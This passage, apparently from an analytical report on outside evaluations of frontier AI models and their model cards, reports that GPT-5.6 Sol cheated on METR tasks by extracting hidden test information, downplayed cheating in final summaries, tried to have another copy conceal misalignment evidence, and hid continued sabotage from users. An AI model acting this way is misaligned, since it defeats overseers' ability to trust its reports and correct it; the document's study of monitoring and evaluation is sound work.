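where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula simplifies to 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). METR looks for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variations on one puzzle don't dominate the result.

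Suppose a model has h = 4 hours and β = 1. On a four-hour task, t/h is 1 and the predicted success rate is 50%. On a one-hour task, it is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, and on a 16-hour task it is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The time horizon for any other success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), which gives this model an 80% time horizon of one hour. A model with the same h but a slope of 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes. Both models would have the same headline figure of four hours, but an employer who needs reliable work would much prefer the one with the steeper slope. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

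METR calculates a confidence interval by resampling. It draws a new set of task families at random, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the spread of the estimates shows how much the result depends on which tasks were in the collection. The interval often runs from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate.

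METR's time-horizon suite has only about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A strong model passes most of the tasks, which leaves few failures for fitting the curve of success rate against task length, so analysis choices that used to make little difference begin to affect the estimate. If METR scored Opus 4.6 as passing every task under 15 minutes, which is better than it actually did, its 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to nine. This is because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

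Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowers the Opus 4.6 estimate by even more, to just over seven hours. METR thinks this is because a handful of tasks has a large effect on the result. The model could instead have seen the published tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the model also did especially well on that type of task elsewhere. The human times are uncertain too, since about one in five individual attempts is more than roughly three times faster or slower than the task's "true" length.

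### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating runs

In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The estimate was precise enough to show that the model was in line with the trend. Seven months later, METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of tasks, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored runs where the model cheated.

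METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate for Sol than for any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model generates reasoning, takes an action and receives the result.

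| Scoring of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The formula helps explain how the same runs can produce both estimates. With a slope of 0.6, roughly that of Opus 4.6, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon should pass about 36% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a 270-hour horizon about 79%. METR's collection stops at 30 hours, so the estimate depends on the results of a fairly small number of long tasks, and cheating affected several of the most informative ones.

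None of the three methods gives the right answer. A model that cheats on a task may have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheating run as a failure probably underestimates its ability. Counting these runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

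METR published all three estimates but did not endorse any of them as a robust measurement of the model, including the 11.3-hour time horizon for Sol that follows its usual rules. METR also cautions that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of Sol.

METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research, would not make fully automated AI research possible, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

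OpenAI's card covers all this in one paragraph, labelled as OpenAI's summary. It explains what a time horizon is and reports that Sol cheated unusually often, that METR did not consider the measurement robust, and that METR did not expect the model to fully automate AI research. This is accurate, but the paragraph omits all three estimates and both confidence intervals. There is a case for leaving out figures that the evaluator itself distrusts, because someone would be sure to quote the most dramatic one. But without them, a reader can't tell whether the measurement was off by a few hours or by a factor of 24.

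The paragraph also includes OpenAI's suggestion, which was not in METR's report, that the cheating may reflect both better instruction following and training that makes the model more persistent. Instruction following is a strange explanation for breaking the rules of a task, but persistence is plausible and agrees with OpenAI's own tests, in which Sol went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did.

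METR drew a different lesson from the same behaviour. It was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, since this suggests OpenAI would also catch something worse. It credited OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of the model and for not training against the chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

METR added that it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might only have learned to avoid detection. It had some reason to think so. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR wrote that a normal pre-release evaluation can't rule out this kind of learning, because checking for it requires deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI's summary leaves out both the reassurance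 and the warning. The warning matters more to readers of the next card, who would otherwise take a lower cheating rate as good news.

### Evaluations of Claude without a time horizon

Earlier in June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find the model's upper limit quickly. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit with these tasks. However, the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

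By September, METR's own tests had become the smaller part of the evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research ability. It used ten days of API access to run a few complementary tests. One was Sunlight, in which the model does open-ended research and writes a report. Another was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. A third tested conceptual reasoning with a set of rated arguments.

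METR used the NanoGPT and argument tests again for Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and worked on similar terms for Claude Mythos 5.2, as METR (2026) reported in November. METR's summary for Opus 5.5 states that it does not assess whether the model has any particular alignment properties, so METR's name in the launch post is not a verdict on whether the model can be trusted.

These tests suit the question better than another set of short coding tasks, since research depends heavily on choosing what to try and judging arguments. But they don't produce a single number that people can compare across companies, and ten days is a short time to learn how to get the best from a new model.

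The change also makes METR's agreement with Anthropic weaker evidence. In the executive summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that METR's testing produced findings consistent with its own assessment of AI research risk. Some agreement is to be expected when most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. It would be close to a replication if METR had measured the model's ability independently. METR can still notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the data, or ask for something that is missing, and an experienced evaluator is much better placed to do that than a reader of the card. But it can't easily find out in ten days that the data are wrong.

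METR has also continued to test public models. On November 20, it published a capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update uses a separate measure, MCI, and has appendices on estimating task difficulty and checking the time-horizon fits, the two areas where the Sol and Opus 4.6 results were most fragile. METR could do this work outside any company's release schedule because the models are public.

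### The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives far more detail about the UK AI Security Institute's tests than about METR's. The institute had early access to Sol and tested it on cyberattacks, sabotage and how easily people could monitor it.

The main cyber test is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so this result alone isn't conclusive. But Sol also scored higher on expert-level hacking challenges, 95% to GPT-5.5's 85%, and got further in a second simulated network that neither model finished. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if it already had a way in and someone told it to. The institute also pointed out that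 the simulated networks were much simpler than real ones.

For the sabotage tests, the institute had Sol work as an AI safety researcher. It found no confirmed case in which the model sabotaged the work on its own initiative. When the institute gave Sol work in which sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of cases. In 76% of those, it mentioned the sabotage in its reasoning but not in its messages to the user.

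In the monitoring tests, the evaluator's access also affected the result as well as the quality of the test. When given machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets, Sol sometimes cheated, called it cheating in its reasoning, and then played it down in its final summary. Monitors that could read the reasoning worked much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions. The institute had Sol's full reasoning but not that of the older models, so it advises caution in comparing them.

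Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive people strategically, has a shorter section. Apollo did not find evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. In 16% of samples, Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions in its card that this could mean either that Sol was less aware of being tested or that it had stopped writing the thought down. In about 70% of samples from one test, Sol was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring. When Apollo gave Sol a reason to answer questions incorrectly, the model's accuracy did not fall, which is modest evidence that it wasn't hiding its abilities.

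These sections are more useful than the METR paragraph because they include counts, comparisons with earlier models and the evaluators' reservations. OpenAI left the figures out of the METR summary, though a three-row table would have fitted in the same space.

### The right to block a conclusion

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR explains in a footnote to its report that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore asks readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

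METR says OpenAI did not use the right that way in practice. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text for confidential material but would not vet the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It was also free to publish anything that depended only on information that is now public.

The legal right still matters because METR's own measurement had failed, and its conclusion rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had pointed to a dangerous model, OpenAI could have blocked the conclusion for as long as the scores remained private. A published report is still good evidence of what METR thought about Sol. But we can infer much less from the absence of an alarming METR report under such an agreement, since OpenAI might have blocked it.

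METR thinks the work is worth doing anyway. It thinks a developer can reasonably check a report for trade secrets, and it values companies being able to share technical details with an outsider in confidence. It also wants to try out how third-party evaluations could work before anyone sets up a formal oversight relationship, which would add friction. It called the Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward".

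The agreement seems right for a pilot, because without it METR would not have had the raw reasoning or the internal incident reports, and the public would know less about Sol's cheating. This argument gets weaker the longer the arrangement lasts. METR had published the same note on independence with its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report seven months earlier, and companies have little reason to accept stricter terms while the informal ones let them cite a respected evaluator in the card.

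An easy improvement would be to let the evaluator disclose that the developer had removed something important, without revealing the developer's secrets. METR has since obtained this right from Anthropic.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports separately from its system cards, and METR has reviewed them since 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, again with an unredacted copy.

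In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February argument about automated research. The updated version covered changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Readers can compare the two versions, which is rarely possible when an evaluator and a developer agree on a text in private.

Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026 covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not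 confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. So the redactions in this case made the company look better, whatever the reason for them. Readers of the public version could not have learned this without an evaluator who was able to report it.

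Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on July 15, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic had placed the model below the threshold for automated research.

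Most of the evidence came from the eleven-week investigation, which METR published on the same day as its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

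Other ways of analysing the index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which is far from a doubling. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

Unreleased models also affected the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models make that explanation hard to maintain. No outsider could have known this from the cards, which is a good reason to let evaluators see more than the model about to be released.

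Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends partly on how much of the speedup comes from AI. METR guesses that most of it does, perhaps 80%, but is very unsure. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, just short of the doubling Anthropic looks for. The same calculation gives 2.4 at the top of the confidence interval. Anthropic had written in the Opus 5.5 card on September 22 that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling attributable to AI. That claim is still narrowly defensible on METR's central estimate.

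Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz, who quotes her, was not surprised by the finding, but notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes the result somewhat more credible, since the researchers were not trying to confirm an existing belief.

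The public can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic says it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also cautions that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

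METR's smaller pilot earlier in the year, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, needed far fewer redactions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could state that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report said so. The more an evaluator sees of how a company makes its models, the more of its evidence competitors would want to read. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary for the investigation but wants Congress to obtain the full report. A government body with the power to demand documents could check the missing evidence without publishing it.

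### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on the company's employees to answer their questions. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

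The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a joint letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy in a way that frightens everyone else. An outsider can't tell who is right without the investigation's findings or the messages to METR.

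Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the case could make evaluations harder. In June, METR cited OpenAI's willingness to share internal incidents as one reason it was reassured about Sol. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs may now answer a questionnaire more cautiously, and METR would have trouble noticing what was missing. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing rules on what its staff may tell an evaluator and by letting the evaluator report when the company refuses to answer a question.

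## What happens when results arrive after the release

An outside evaluator may not finish before the launch, even if the company's staff answer every question. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and its estimates often come out a month or more after the model's release. By then the company has published the model card and journalists have compared the launch-day scores.

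### Why agent tests take weeks

METR's 1,000 or so runs should take only about a day in theory, but most of the work comes before and after them. To test an unreleased model, METR has to set up access controls and sort out unfamiliar behaviour in the company's API. To test a model with downloadable weights, it has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, since some of METR's tasks are private. It also has to fix any failures unrelated to the model's ability.

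During the main runs, the software often breaks or a task proves faulty, and METR has to restart. Afterwards, staff check whether the model had enough tokens, because a model that ran out would look weaker than it is. Several people also review each run that looks like cheating, which presumably takes longer for a model that cheats as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Before the September releases, Anthropic gave METR ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and ten with Claude Opus 5.5. A full time-horizon evaluation of either model could have taken all ten days, leaving no time for a restart. That may be why METR ran a handful of tasks instead. After its short test of Mythos 5 in June, METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

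### How long the delays are

METR keeps a dated list of the models it has added to its time-horizon page. The table compares those dates with the companies' release dates.

| Model | Release | METR's estimate added | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | February 3, 2026 | 77 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | November 19, 2025 | None |
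| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | February 4, 2026 | 55 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | February 20, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 36 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 (selected organisations) | May 8, 2026 | 31 days |

The two same-day results were possible because OpenAI had given METR early access. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) confirms that METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the release. For the other six models, the median delay is about 34 days.

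Testing time can explain a delay of 15 days but hardly one of 77. METR was switching to a larger set of tasks around the turn of the year, which probably delayed its results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. It added the two models on consecutive days in February, and listed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a second time along with Gemini 3 Pro.

On May 8, 2026, METR named Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a published estimate. METR has limited staff and gives priority to evaluations that inform risk assessments. It publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the result. A model may therefore be missing because METR never tested it or did not trust the result, and METR warns against treating the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

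METR sometimes revises an estimate after publishing it. On March 3, eleven days after adding Opus 4.6, it corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting that had affected its measurements. Anyone who had charted the February figure then had to update it.

These delays are long compared with the time a model stays current. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after 69 days. If an estimate for Fable 5.1 had taken the median 34 days, buyers could have used the estimate for about half of those 69 days. An estimate that took as long as Gemini 3 Pro's would have arrived after the model was replaced.

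The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models together. If METR publishes such an update every quarter, results for a model released just after one could take three months to appear, but the models in each update will be easier to compare.

### Claude Mythos Preview

An evaluator with early access to a model may still publish its results after the release. METR tested a version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model on April 7, but did not post a time horizon until May 8.

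Before the release, METR found that Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two, according to *METR*, an online reference page about the organisation. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to develop, test and implement these insights. But Mythos Preview judged ideas poorly, tested too few hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions. Five insights from one task are also a small sample. If both models had a 60% chance of finding each insight independently, Mythos Preview would find at least two more than Opus 4.6 about 17% of the time.

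Other people tried to estimate the time horizon while they waited. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, included an estimate with a warning in capitals that it was not the real score. A reader commenting on another LessWrong post, *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, based an estimate on scores from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8% and Mythos Preview 93.9%. By the reader's conversion, the time horizon had risen from 6 hours to 34.4 hours in 61 days. At that rate it would double every 24 days, compared with about 4.3 months in METR's recent data. The reader had doubts about the method because nobody knew the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified.

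METR's own estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The same day, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

People waited a month for METR's estimate, but it did not settle how fast models were improving, because it was compatible with both an ordinary improvement and an extraordinary one. METR puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 16 hours, the doubling time between the two models was 147 days, slightly slower than the trend. If it was 55 hours, the doubling time was 28 days, nearly as fast as the reader's estimate.

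*You're gonna need a bigger boat* calls for tasks that take a person between 16 hours and five days, and argues that METR has the money to add them. Longer tasks would let METR measure more capable models, but they would take a long time to prepare. If three experts each spent 40 hours on a task to establish its length, 50 such tasks would need 6,000 hours of skilled work, about three years for one person. Many people could share the work, but METR would still have to recruit them, write the tasks and check that nobody could cheat on them. METR needs to do this well before the model it wants to measure arrives.

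### Claude Mythos 5.2

METR's observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, 2026. Anthropic published them in its model card when it launched the model 47 days later, on November 9.

In September, METR considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, based mainly on the NanoGPT speed test and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. On November 5, it published its eleven-week assessment of research at Anthropic. Drawing on far more internal information than it had in September, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of about 1.9.

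The two documents are consistent, because a company can work much faster with a model that still needs people to direct it. But Anthropic's threshold also covers dramatic acceleration, so the November evidence matters more for the card's verdict. Mowshowitz objected strongly that Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold only days after METR's report, and readers need that report to see how close the decision was.

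METR handled the overlap well. In its summary, it dates the observations, explains that they came before the larger assessment, and links to that assessment. It also identifies the version it tested, which is listed in the assessment as "Model 3 Early". The name suggests that Anthropic kept developing the model afterwards, so the September findings may understate what Anthropic released. Anthropic could have asked METR for a short update during those 47 days, though METR's staff were busy with the larger assessment for much of that time.

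Reviews of risk reports can also come out after the models have changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed an August report on October 20. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced a new approach to independent evaluators. A late review of this kind loses less value than a late score, because a method that could miss a serious risk in July could probably miss one in October too, unless the company has changed the method.

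### Releasing without every result

In August 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna for ordinary chats but kept the July versions in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol were then in use at once, with separate cards. METR's June report therefore does not describe the Sol that most people were using by mid-August.

OpenAI did not run its AI self-improvement tests on the August versions. It explained that Sol performed similarly to the July version on several other tests, and that the July version had been below the High threshold. This is a reasonable shortcut for a small update, but it works only if any change in research ability would also affect the results of the other tests.

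OpenAI also skipped one of its three biology tests for the Critical threshold. The third result could not have changed the verdict, because OpenAI decides by majority and the model had already scored below the limit on the other two. But the July version had come closest to the limit on the skipped test, scoring 0.529 against 0.600. On the other two, it had scored 7.6% against a limit of 30% and 13.7% against a limit of 90%. Readers could have learned more from the missing result than from either of the others about whether a later model might soon reach Critical.

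For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested checkpoints that it called near-final and representative. It said it had added no new training meant to improve cyber skills between those checkpoints and the final models. This helps readers judge how well the results apply to the final models, but their cyber skills could still have changed, since training for other purposes can also make a model better at hacking. One of the 13 simulated attacks has no result for Sol, and OpenAI calculated its pass rate of 83.3% from the other 12. Including the missing attack would have made the rate 84.6% if Sol had passed it and 76.9% if Sol had failed.

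Companies sometimes say that their results are unfinished. In its July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI described its results on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) as interim and said it expected the comparisons between models to change. It used the same wording in August. OpenAI did not say when the results would be final.

The August card also contains an unresolved disagreement between simulated tests and trials with real users. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for Sol, a statistically significant drop. In the trials with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers. OpenAI had both results when it released the model, and promised to verify the test results, investigate the difference and keep monitoring the model after the launch.

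A launch post can also include a claim whose evidence has not yet been published. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it reported that a scientific model trained by Mythos 5 had outperformed a recent model published in *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller. It planned to publish the results "in the coming months". Such a claim gets most of its attention on launch day, when nobody outside the company can check it. Anthropic released the next version of Mythos less than three months after Mythos 5.

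### What change logs record

Companies can also edit a card after publication. OpenAI added six entries to the GPT-6 Astra card's change log in the model's first 26 days, and the changes were of very different kinds.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| September 9 | Explained how its alignment tests relate to training, and added limitations |
| September 9 | Revised the section on the model's reasoning about how it will be graded, removed a chart and added examples |
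| September 22 | Corrected HealthBench values that came from a wrong configuration |
| September 22 | Added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| September 22 | Noted that it had updated some alignment tests, with Astra's new results in the appendix |
| September 29 | Added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra |

The HealthBench entry gives a date and a reason but not the old or new scores. Someone who had used the original scores would need a saved copy of the card to find out whether the mistake mattered. OpenAI handled the updated alignment tests better, because it left the earlier results in the main text and put the new ones in the appendix, so readers can compare them. The removed chart is harder to judge. OpenAI says it removed the chart to reduce confusion, which may be true, but crossing it out and adding an explanation would have been even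 less confusing.

The entry for the always-on agents raises a different problem, because they are a new product and someone who read the card on release day would have had no reason to check it again at the end of the month.

OpenAI can also mark an addition in the text itself. On August 3, it added results from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to the July card for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content that an agent reads. The addition gave readers a harder test than the older one in the July card, which covered prompt injections through connected services and was no longer informative because Sol had scored a perfect 1.000.

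Anthropic's change logs record corrections of some basic mistakes. One day after publishing the *Claude Mythos Preview system card* (2026), Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to the wrong model. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Long cards make such errors likely, since the developer may be finishing a document of some 200 pages while an evaluator is still revising its report, and may not notice that the two no longer agree.

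The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a more important mistake. For 16 days, its executive summary described the alignment risk as "low", while the full text described it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25, in the same batch of edits as its BenchCAD correction, and the log gives both the old and the new wording. In its August risk report, Anthropic then raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low. It explained in the September card for Fable 5.1 that it had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

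The June edit was a correction, because Anthropic had already reached the "very low" verdict when it published the card. The August change was an update based on new evidence. A change log should distinguish corrections from updates so that readers can tell whether a company described its evidence wrongly or has since learned something.

Later cards can also revise an older model's scores without any entry in the older card's log. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the launch figures. Using later versions allows a fairer comparison with what customers can use now, but Sol's score in the Astra card may then differ from the one in Sol's own card even if nobody made a mistake.

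### Late cards in 2025

In 2025, developers sometimes published the entire model card after releasing the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March and published its card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published its card in late August. METR published its own estimate of Grok 4's performance on agent tasks on July 20, about a month before xAI's card.

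Both companies now publish cards for their main models, and Google had one ready when it launched Gemini 3 Pro. Outside results can still arrive late, as the 77-day wait for METR's estimate of that model shows.

### Waiting for results or amending the card

Delaying a release until the results arrive is the obvious way to make sure that a card is complete. A change log is less effective because most people see a score once, in a launch chart or a news story, and never learn that the company later corrected it. A company that waited for its outside evaluators would also have to take an unwelcome result into account before it had customers, press coverage and revenue to lose.

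But waiting for every result could delay a release by a month, which is a long time when a model stays current for about ten weeks. Meanwhile, customers would have to use an older model that may be worse or less safe. Waiting would also give evaluators the power to hold up a release. If a release depended on METR finishing, the company would have a strong reason to press METR for a quick answer or choose a faster evaluator.

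Delaying a public release also does little to reduce the risks of automated AI research, because a company can use a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic's engineers used Mythos 5.2 for large software migrations before its launch. For this kind of risk, an evaluator needs access before staff start relying on the model.

A safety margin in an assessment can spare some later models the wait for a new one. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assessed the risk from both the model and the next six months of development, using an aggressive extrapolation of its time-horizon trend. If the trend held, a somewhat stronger model would not need a completely new assessment, but METR cautioned that it could not rule out a break in the trend. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would have grown to about seven hours in half a year. METR's extrapolation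 presumably allowed for more than that, but its estimate for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months later, was at least 16 hours. A margin like this is useful only if someone regularly checks that the trend still holds.

OpenAI skipped the biology test after asking whether the result could change the decision. That suggests a better rule than waiting for every result or for none. Delaying Mythos Preview for a month to obtain an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours would probably have changed nothing. A test that could move a model across a capability threshold is worth waiting for, particularly if the company has not yet built the safeguards required at the higher level. For other tests, the company could list in the card what is unfinished, who is doing it and when it expects the result.

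The company could also commit in advance to measures such as stricter filters or narrower access if a late result is worse than a stated level. This works when customers use the model through the company's servers, because the company can change the service the same day. A company that releases downloadable weights cannot recall them, so it has much more reason to wait for the results before release.

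## Which results are left out, and how to tell

Some results are missing from a model card because they were not ready by release, and others because the developer did not run the test. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that ARC-AGI-3 results were not available at the time of release. It also wrote that it had not run its older automated tests of AI research, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. The summary table has no row for ARC-AGI-3, whose score was late, or for the research tests, whose scores will probably never exist.

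### Why a result may be missing

| Reason | Example | How a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Never run | LatchBio's private biology tests on OpenAI's and Google's models | Anthropic says so in its card |
| Unfinished | ARC-AGI-3 for Fable 5.1 | Anthropic says so in its card |
| Dropped as saturated | Anthropic's older AI research tests | Earlier models had passed the human baseline |
| Published elsewhere | OpenAI's self-improvement tests for GPT-6 Astra | They are in the system card, not the launch post |
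| Redacted | Many of Anthropic's indicators of faster AI research | Anthropic mentions the redaction |
| Run but withheld | Probably many of the scores Anthropic gave METR | METR mentions them in its summary |

It is hardest to find out whether a company never ran a test or ran it and withheld the result, because the card looks the same either way. Readers depend on someone else who saw the results. For example, METR writes in a footnote to its Mythos 5.1 summary that it judged the upper limit of the model's ability partly from information it can't disclose. Readers can't check that information, but they know that the published evidence is incomplete.

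A company can also say up front that some results will come later. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, it published results for coding, biology and cybersecurity and promised a larger set for the general release. It also promised, in the preview's system card, to publish an updated card. It kept both promises in July, so the early gaps did little harm.

Comparing successive cards can reveal dropped tests that change logs miss, because each log covers only one card. Two days after publishing its June card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic logged a small correction to the effort level at which it had reported the model doing best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated vending-machine business. The September card has no section on Vending-Bench, and no log records the omission.

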